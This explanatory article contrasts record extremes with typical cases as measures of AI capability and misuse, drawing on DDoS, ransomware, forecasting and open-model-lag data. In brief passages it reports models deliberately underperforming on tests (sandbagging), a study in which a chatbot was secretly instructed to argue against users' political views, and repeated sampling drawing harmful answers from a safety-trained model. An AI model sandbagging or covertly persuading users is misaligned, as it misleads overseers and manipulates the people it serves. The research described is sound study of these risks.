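# Record Extremes and Typical Cases as Indicators of Trends in AI Capability and Misuse

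## What a maximum measures and what a typical value measures

Reports on artificial intelligence (AI) and computer security often lead with an extreme value, such as the best score any model has reached on a test, the largest attack on a network, or the costliest failure. Such a value depends both on how much the quantity varies from case to case and on how many cases there were. The extreme can therefore rise because the cases themselves have changed, or only because there were more of them. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, and much of what they found about sprint times and city sizes also applies to test scores and cyberattacks.

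Extremes and totals can move in opposite directions. Cloudflare, whose network protects more than a fifth of the web, reports regularly on distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker makes many machines flood a target with traffic until it fails. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) blocked 18.2 million attacks on the network layer, the part of the internet that moves raw packets of data. That was up from 10.0 million in the first quarter and 13.2 million in the second, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 attacks above one terabit (a trillion bits) per second, 805 of them in the second quarter, which leaves 130 for the first. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter.

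Most attacks stayed small throughout. Nearly 97% of those in the first half of the year were below 500 megabits per second, and 98% of those in the third quarter were below one gigabit per second. The total number of attacks rose steadily, while the number above one terabit per second rose sixfold and then fell by two thirds, so a headline reporting either trend would have been accurate.

### The terms

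The maximum is the largest value in a set of observations. A record is a value higher than every earlier value in the same series, and by convention the first entry also counts as a record (Wergen 2012, *Records in stochastic processes*). Wergen suggests that people remember records because they "show the boundary of what has been possible so far". A series of records can rise or stay level but never fall, because each record stands until a higher value replaces it. The record for the largest attack in history therefore did not fall when very large attacks became less frequent in the third quarter. Cloudflare's count of very large attacks can fall, because it is the number of attacks above a fixed threshold.

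Half the observations lie below the median and half lie above it, and "typical case" here means the median or a value close to it. Percentiles generalise the idea, so 99% of observations lie below the 99th percentile. Collecting more data from the same source makes an estimate of the median or the 99th percentile more precise without systematically raising it, whereas the maximum can only stay the same or rise as observations accumulate.

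"Attempts" are the cases from which a maximum is taken, such as models tested, queries sent or organisations attacked. News stories usually report the maximum but not the number of attempts.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are far more common than under the bell-shaped normal curve. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human heights with the populations of towns. The tallest man in the record books stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. Someone who knew one adult's height could roughly estimate the heights of others, but knowing one town's population would help very little in estimating the next.

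### How attempts raise the maximum

An extreme result becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows, even if nothing else changes. If a single draw stays below some threshold with probability p, then n independent draws all stay below it with probability p^n, and at least one exceeds it with probability 1 − p^n. On a normal curve, a single draw lands more than four standard deviations above the mean about three times in 100,000. SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) puts the chance that at least one of 10,000 draws does so at 27%.

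*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected maximum of a normal sample of between two and a hundred million draws. In standard deviations above the mean, the expected maximum is approximately (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, where n is the number of draws. This is 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. Another hundredfold increase, to a million draws, raises it only to 4.9.

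Those figures are averages, and individual maxima vary around them. SAS simulated 5,000 samples of 1,000 draws each from a normal distribution. The middle half of the maxima fell between about 3.0 and 3.4, but the lowest was 2.3 and the highest 5.2. Every sample had the same size and came from the same distribution, so these differences were due entirely to chance.

The maximum grows much faster with the number of draws when the distribution has a heavy tail. The standard model is the power law, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is (x/m)^(−a), where m is the smallest possible value and the exponent a sets how fast the tail thins out. (Newman's own exponent is larger by one, because it describes the density of values rather than the chance of exceeding them.) Newman derives the maximum by noting that the largest of n draws should lie near the value that one draw in n exceeds. Setting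 (x/m)^(−a) equal to 1/n and solving for x gives x = m × n^(1/a). A hundredfold rise in attempts therefore multiplies the typical maximum by 100^(1/a), which is 10 when a = 2 and 100 when a = 1. Newman's estimate for American cities corresponds to a = 1.3, which gives a factor of about 35.

The table sets these cases beside a quantity with a ceiling, a score that falls anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal chance.

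| | Score from 0 to 100, all values equally likely | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Power law, a = 2 (multiples of the smallest value) | Power law, a = 1 (multiples of the smallest value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Typical maximum, 100 draws | 99 | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Typical maximum, 10,000 draws | 99.99 | 3.9 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Typical maximum, 1,000,000 draws | 99.9999 | 4.9 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

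The median has a single row because it does not depend on the number of draws. The average is a worse guide to the typical case, at least when the tail is heavy. Newman points out that a power law with a = 1 or less has an infinite mean. Any finite sample still has an average, but it varies widely from one sample to the next, depending on whether the sample includes an extremely large value.

In AI, the number of attempts can differ enormously between a test and ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if one query in a million draws out a harmful answer,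 a model that handles a million queries a day will produce one such answer a day on average. They also put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training. When they took one answer per request, built from the most likely word at each step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request from the same model, 74% got at least one.

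Jones and colleagues also explain how maxima relate to percentiles. The 99th percentile is roughly the worst result to expect from 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile is roughly the worst to expect from 10,000. A maximum is in effect a high percentile whose level depends on the number of attempts, so maxima from different numbers of attempts estimate different percentiles.

If the distribution of attack sizes had stayed the same, the 38% rise in attacks in the third quarter should have brought 38% more giant attacks, or about 1,100. Cloudflare counted 251. The share of attacks that were giant fell from roughly one in 16,000 in the second quarter to one in 73,000 in the third. The number of attempts cannot explain this fall, so the upper tail must have thinned. The reason is less clear. Cloudflare says it was "possibly" police action against four large botnets (networks of hijacked devices).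 However, The Hacker News dates that action to March, and giant attacks increased sixfold in the following quarter, so this explanation requires a delay of several months.

### Three families of tails

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Its central theorem plays the role for maxima that the central limit theorem plays for averages. It concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution, suitably rescaled. Wergen explains that if the distribution of this rescaled maximum settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, it can have only three shapes, and the tail of the original distribution determines which.

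The maxima of bounded quantities follow what statisticians call a Weibull distribution. Sprinting is an example. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) collected the yearly best times of 5,618 male athletes from 1991 to 2023, up to five per runner. They estimated that the fastest 100 metres a man could run under present conditions is 9.56 seconds, with a 95% confidence bound of 9.49. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58. For women, they estimated a limit of 10.34 seconds, compared with a record of 10.49 that has stood since 1988.

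Thin-tailed quantities have no fixed end point, but their large values become rare faster than under any power law. Human height is thin-tailed for practical purposes, and its maxima follow a Gumbel distribution. Heavy-tailed quantities such as city populations have power-law tails, and their maxima follow a Fréchet distribution.

The family of distribution determines how surprising a big jump in the record should be. When a new record occurs in a power-law series, the chance that it is at least double the old one is 2^(−a), whatever the old record was. That chance is 50% when a = 1 and 25% when a = 2. In a normal series whose record is four standard deviations above the mean, the chance that the next record passes five is below 1%. A doubling of the record is therefore routine in a power-law series but strong evidence of a new mechanism in a normal one. The record alone is not enough to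 identify the family, and Newman warns that a power law is only one of several curves that can fit a broad, lopsided set of measurements.

Common measures in AI and security fall into different families. Scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) are usually bounded at 100%, so once the best model scores 97%, later advances can add at most three points. Losses from data breaches are heavy-tailed, and one incident can exceed thousands of others combined. The family also depends on the scale of measurement. The same improvement in a model might add two points to a score near 100% and double the length of the tasks the model can finish, because task length has no such ceiling.

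### Three questions and three views

People use figures like these to settle three questions: what is possible, what is common, and what is changing.

A maximum is good evidence about what is possible, because one genuine observation is enough, however many failures preceded it. Usain Bolt's 9.58-second 100 metres proved that a human could run that fast. But a record doesn't show how much more improvement is possible. The claim that 9.56 seconds is near the limit is based on more than 25,000 race times, and the record alone could not have supported it.

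The median measures what is common, as does a count of how often values pass a threshold that matters. That threshold need not be high. Cloudflare notes that an attack of 100 megabits per second, a ten-thousandth of the rate that counts as giant, can overwhelm a server. The owner of an unprotected website therefore has reason to care about ordinary attacks and little reason to care about the largest one ever seen.

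Change is the hardest of the three because either kind of figure can mislead about it. The maximum can rise just because there are more attempts. New records keep arriving, though ever more rarely, even in a series without drift (a real shift of the whole distribution over time). The median can stay the same while the tail grows or shrinks several times over. A record is also an unstable baseline for scoring. Swimming's official points system scores each swim against the current world record, and *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) treats this as a defect because the record is "itself a random extreme". After one exceptional swim sets a new record, any given time earns fewer points than before.

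Some would watch the record, because it shows what someone can already do and may show what many will soon be able to do. Others would watch the typical case, because it describes what most users and most victims encounter and does not rise merely because more people tried. A third group would model the whole distribution, including the tail, and estimate both the record and the median from it. Einmahl and He take this third approach. They do not extrapolate from the historical list of world records because they consider it too little data for an accurate estimate. Jones and colleagues apply the approach to language models. They used 900 test queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

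## The case for watching the record

An attacker who wants to break into a power company needs only one AI model that can find a way in, even if every other model on the market fails. People who watch the record start from cases like this one, in which the outcome depends on the best available system rather than the average one.

### One success is enough

A success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. A model that has written one working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) can write exploits, even if it fails at later tasks, whereas a failure may only reflect a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a model, available for anyone to download, that produced working exploits against a widely used program for about $1,000 each. A small criminal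 group can afford that, even if most other models fail at the same work.

Retries strengthen the argument, because an attacker who can see at once whether an exploit works can discard the failures and try again. If a model completes a task on one attempt in twenty, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 independent attempts and 95% after 60.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives figures of this kind in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, on 19 software tasks that METR estimated would each take a person more than eight hours. It usually ran each task six times. The model solved 14 of the 19 at least once, but only four on every run. Someone who can pick out the best of six tries could therefore use the model for 74% of these tasks,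 while an employer who can't check the work could safely hand over only four.

Some failed attempts are significant setbacks. A failed intrusion can alert the defender, and a failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and weeks of work. The argument is strongest where failures are minor setbacks and success is easy to recognise, which is true of much of computer security but less of biology.

AI developers apply similar reasoning in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would call for stronger protections. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before it deploys a model. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI fears that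 such a model could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors", meaning that one person or group could do the damage alone, and an average over all users would obscure such a case.

Testers can also miss a model's best performance, and OpenAI allows for this. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company treating the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound. Some models may also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One response OpenAI lists is to assume "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored had it tried. Both approaches move the estimate closer to the model's maximum.

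Version 2 dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising it because a new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. The judgement concerns what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", which most of its users will never give it.

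Even so, the framework does not rely on maximum performance alone. The lower, "High" threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps "novice" actors, people with only basic training, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. An expert's best result with the model can't show how far novices get. A model meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That depends on the usual benefit across the whole staff, so one exceptional result would not be enough.

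### When one event outweighs the rest

Heavy tails supply a separate argument, which concerns past harm that adds up across events. If the power law's exponent a is below 1, the expected ratio of the total of n events to the largest of them tends to 1/(1 − a) as n grows. At a = 0.5 the total is on average twice the largest event, so all the other events together, even thousands of them, add on average only as much as the largest one. The ratio averages 5 at a = 0.8 and 10 at a = 0.9.

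The formula can be derived roughly as follows. Suppose the largest event has size M, and a new draw from the same power law would exceed it with probability p. The other events are draws that fell below M, and when M is large, such draws average close to (a/(1 − a)) × M × p. There are about n of them, so they sum to roughly (a/(1 − a)) × M × np. On average, a new draw has about a 1 in n chance of exceeding the largest of n draws, so np averages about 1. The other events therefore sum to about a/(1 − a) times M, and adding M itself gives a total of M/(1 − a).

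Typical cases are a very poor guide to the total in such a series. With a = 0.5, the median event is four times the smallest possible size (the minimum), so multiplying the median by 10,000 events gives an estimated total of 40,000 times the minimum. But the largest of 10,000 events is typically about 100 million times the minimum, and the total will be around twice that. The estimate would be too low by a factor of about 5,000.

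New records matter in the same way. At a = 0.5, a new record has a 71% chance of being at least double the old one, and a record twice the old one is about as large, on average, as all earlier events combined. If a city or an insurer had based its budget on all its past losses, one such event would use it up.

All of this depends on a being below 1. Above that value the mean is finite, and the total grows in proportion to n while the largest event grows only as n^(1/a). With 10,000 events, the largest typically makes up about 1.5% of the total at a = 1.5 and about 0.5% at a = 2. Newman's estimate for American cities, 1.3, is already above 1. So the strong form of the argument needs a measured exponent for the particular harm, which is difficult to get because the measurement depends on the few largest events. The money people can lose and the number who can die are also limited, so no real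 harm follows a power law at every size. For most kinds of harm that limit is far away, and until events come near it the totals behave much as the formula predicts.

OpenAI reasons similarly when it chooses which risks to track. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it sets the bar that high so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It also restricts its closest tracking to harms that nobody could cause in the same way without frontier AI. A list of past incidents may contain no such harm, so the company watches the capability record and tries to act before one occurs.

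### How long a record stays rare

A record set by a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, need not be a serious concern if the developer can refuse dangerous requests. That protection lasts until an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, matches the record. Several groups have measured this lag between closed and open-weight models.

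These sources use different methods. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares the best open and closed models on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index for cybersecurity. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports AISI's tests of models attacking simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

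*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months on average |
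| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, best open model | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

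The estimates run from two months to seven, which is short by the standards of most technologies. They don't show the gap closing steadily, because AISI's figure fell while Epoch AI's rose, and the uncertainty is large. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the Capabilities Index and the closed GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares scores at a given date instead of counting months. It uses chess-style ratings from the Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, by 7 in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026. On the usual chess scale, a 174-point lead means winning about 73% of the votes, and a 49-point lead about 57%. Most visitors would struggle to notice a 49-point gap in a single conversation.

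Raschka's figures depend on when the lag is measured. The best open model in his comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag is smallest on the day such a model is released and grows daily until a better open one appears.

Counting back from an open model's release can also make a record seem to spread faster than it did. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024, which is the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o in mid-May. But his method would give Llama 3.1 the same 71 days whether it equalled GPT-4o or only beat the closed models before it. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, averaged four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result on each was 100. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and Llama 3.1 only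 86. DeepSeek V3, another open model, roughly matched GPT-4o in December with 94.1. By that measure, GPT-4o's performance took seven months to become freely available. Counting forward from a record until an open model matches it is a better guide for anyone planning for a new record to spread, though the answer comes later.

The cost of a given capability also falls. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. In September 2026 Mozilla, which has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open-source software, found that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at 30% of the list price. If these patterns hold, a capability that requires a data centre and a company account this year may require only a gaming computer next year.

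The weak step in this argument is assuming that models with equal scores are equally useful. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models lagged by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune a model towards the style of a well-known test. If the private benchmarks are the fairer comparison, such training and tuning account for about half of the apparent catching up on the public ones. The two sets may instead test different skills. Stanford HAI also warns that high scores do not always carry over into practical use.

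The inference has also held up in a harder test on cybersecurity. AISI built three simulated networks, too new for anyone to have trained on, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. Neither model finished the hardest network. Kimi's weights became public in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI values the lag as advance notice of when frontier capabilities will be available without a closed developer's protections, and in this case the notice seems to have been roughly accurate.

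Customers behave as if the remaining difference matters. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that many people keep paying for the best model for this reason. A level of capability that buyers paid extra for in spring can be free by autumn, but by then they may want a higher one.

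Ordinary use changes even more slowly. According to Stanford HAI, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of organisations now use AI. Those figures count any use at all, so they can be high even when most work is done without AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025.

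The lag therefore matters most to people who worry about misuse, because a criminal needs only access to a model, which comes when the weights are released. An economist interested in wages or output can treat the release date as the earliest point at which widespread effects could begin, but can't infer from it how long those effects will take.

### Forecasts that fell short of the record

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

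His clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best AI score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The table shows this question alongside others he scored. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming problems, and a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate.

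| Question | Forecast | Outcome | About a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | No |
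| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | No |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: none | None | No |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

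These misses share a cause, so they are closer to one failed forecast than to several. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd often forecast values between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued in mathematics, programming and task length, so the forecasts in all three areas were too low.

"Follow the record" is also vague advice, because the forecast depends on which part of the record is extrapolated. In January 2026, Cotra predicted what METR's time horizon at 50% success would be at the end of the year. It was then about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave 16 hours, the trend since 2024 gave 43, and the trend in 2025 alone gave 54. She chose 24. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected in March to about 12, with a range of 5 to 66. Cotra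 raised her December forecast to more than 100 hours. She concluded in Planned Obsolescence that she would have done better to extrapolate from the latest year than from the last seven.

Some other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They were forecasting less far ahead than Todd, which must have helped. But their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than his figure for a year later, so not everyone was underestimating AI progress in mathematics.

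Some people also expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described an unusually fast rise to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario's predictions were too early on most measures but too low on revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

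Most of the striking failures in Todd's list are on questions about the frontier. The best score on a benchmark by a given date is a maximum over every model tested, so doing well on these questions depends on forecasting maxima well. Forecasters did better on questions about ordinary life. They underestimated AI-assisted work by less than two percentage points, and Todd's own range included the result. Most also correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, even though the FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% over the same months.

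## The case for watching the typical case

People who watch the typical case start from the fact that a record depends on one observation. If that observation is a typo or a fluke, the record is misleading, no matter how many sound observations surround it.

### Why one bad value barely moves a median

Suppose an analyst collects five ransom payments, of $100,000, $120,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $300,000. The maximum is $300,000, the mean is $174,000 and the median is $150,000. The analyst then types an extra zero and records the largest payment as $3 million. This makes the maximum ten times too high and raises the mean to $714,000, more than twice the largest genuine payment, but the median is still $150,000.

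The median can move a little. If the extra zero is added to the smallest payment, turning $100,000 into $1 million, the median rises to $200,000, the next value in the list. One wrong entry can't raise the median further than that, but it can raise the maximum or the mean by any amount. Three of the five entries would have to be wrong before the median could be off by any amount. Statisticians call this resistance to bad values robustness.

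Errors are also especially likely to become records. A mistakenly high value goes to the top of the list and stays there until someone corrects it or a larger value replaces it, while a mistakenly low one goes unnoticed. If each entry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an extra zero, a list of 10,000 entries has a 63% chance of containing at least one such error. The error would be obvious in a list of human heights, but it is hard to spot in a heavy-tailed series such as ransom payments, where a value ten times the usual size is plausible.

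### Who picks the record

Security reports often give the time of the fastest attack, a minimum that has the same weaknesses as a record maximum. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time intruders take to move from the first computer they break into to another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds, about a sixty-fourth of the average. The highlights in the company's executive summary begin with the 27-second record, while the subtitle of its press release gives the 29-minute average.

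The headline of Cerrudo (2026), *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, gives the fastest case rather than a typical one. CrowdStrike's broader finding was that attackers had exploited 91% of the flaws in its sample within 48 hours of demonstration code becoming public. The sample contained only exploited flaws, so the 91% figure doesn't describe flaws in general.

A reporter can also choose which series to search for a record. For the third quarter of 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a record 2,830 ransomware victims, as counted by the security firm Check Point. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported a record 2,627 claimed attacks, as counted by the research site Comparitech. *BlackFog Q3 2026 Ransomware Report* (Robb, 2026) announced the "highest Q3 total on record" for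 publicly disclosed attacks, a much easier record to set because it compares the quarter only with earlier third quarters. If quarterly totals had no trend, the latest of 40 quarters would have a 1 in 40 chance of being the highest, but the latest of the ten third quarters among them would have a 1 in 10 chance. Since two firms with different counts both found an outright record, the rise is probably real.

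An average is also easier to plan with. CrowdStrike used to advise security teams to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and fix it within 60. When its 2018 report put the average breakout time at 1 hour 58 minutes, a team that followed the rule would have beaten the average intruder. By the 2025 report, the average had fallen to 48 minutes. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive as saying the rule was "kind of dead". A single very fast intruder could have beaten the rule in any year, so the record for the fastest breakout would not have shown when the rule stopped working.

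The typical case can also be worrying. Columbus also cites figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long criminals who break into a network take to pass their access to a second group. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a larger change than in most records.

All these figures come from vendors, which sell protection, see mainly the attacks on their own customers, and decide what to publish. CrowdStrike's breakout figure is also an average, and a few slow intrusions probably pull it above the median, because breakout times can't fall below zero but can run to many hours.

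### What ransomware victims pay

Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, publishes the mean and median ransom paid in its own cases. The latest figures come from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The figures for late 2025 come from Coveware (2026), and those for the third quarter of 2025 come from SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. The values for early 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes that Coveware reported a quarter later.

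| Quarter | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $377,000 | $140,000 | 2.7 |
| Q4 2025 | $592,000 | $325,000 | 1.8 |
| Q1 2026 | about $680,000 | $300,000 | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,881,000 | $150,000 | 12.5 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,000 | $400,000 | 2.6 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the mean ransom payment nearly tripled while the median halved. Coveware attributes the gap mainly to "a handful" of very large payments, and says much of the rise came from law firms that a group called Silent Ransom had threatened to expose by publishing stolen files. A small company relying on the mean would have concluded that ransoms were rising sharply, although the typical paying victim had paid less than before. In the third quarter, the mean fell and the median rose.

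The median also fluctuated, though, more than doubling twice in five quarters. A median is robust to a few extreme values, but not to a small sample or a change in who the victims are. SecurityWeek reports that Coveware attributed the low figures of late 2025 partly to large companies refusing to pay, which left smaller payments as a larger share of the sample.

The typical case also depends on which population is measured. Nearly 80% of Coveware's incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment, so the median payment across all victims was zero, and the $400,000 figure is typical only of those who paid.

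### A chatbot's best case and its ordinary effect

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. Everyone spent four weeks getting used to the ordinary version, and then the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks.

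One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but ended with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). One open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval about 17 to 25). On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was 0.36.

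The covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid people to chat and added features that steered them towards economics. Even among people who received the argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

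The 21 points are the effect a chatbot can have on someone who sits through an argument with it, and the 1 point is how far opinion would move across all users if a company quietly gave its chatbot such instructions. Both are averages over a group, so neither is strictly a maximum. But the larger figure comes from conditions that favour persuasion and seldom arise in ordinary use, and earlier experiments on AI persuasion mostly produced figures of this kind.

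A small effect in the typical case can still be large in total. Taken at face value, a 1-point effect across ten million users is a net change of 100,000 people. Open argument would change as many if about 480,000 of those users had such a conversation, so a forecaster needs to know how many would. Velez and colleagues think these conversations are rare. They also note that an effect as small as the covert one could matter in a close election, and that a company that pushed harder than they did might have a larger effect, at a greater risk of discovery.

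### Reliability and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. They distinguish inventing new methods, building products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, with each stage moving at its own speed. A record score belongs to the first stage, but most economic effects come only with the last, so they expect the largest changes to take decades. They say they are describing "the median outcome", but they give no probabilities for it.

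Reliability is one reason for the delay. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over two years on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may do better. One of the paper's twelve measures shows how a model can score highly without being dependable. The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task over repeated runs. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

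Suppose two models both average 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, for a consistency of 1, while the second solves each task half the time, for a consistency of 0. If each model tries every task six times and only its best result counts, the first still solves 50% of the tasks, but the second solves about 98%. The second would hold the record, yet a business that can't check the answers would do better with the first, because it could learn which tasks to give it.

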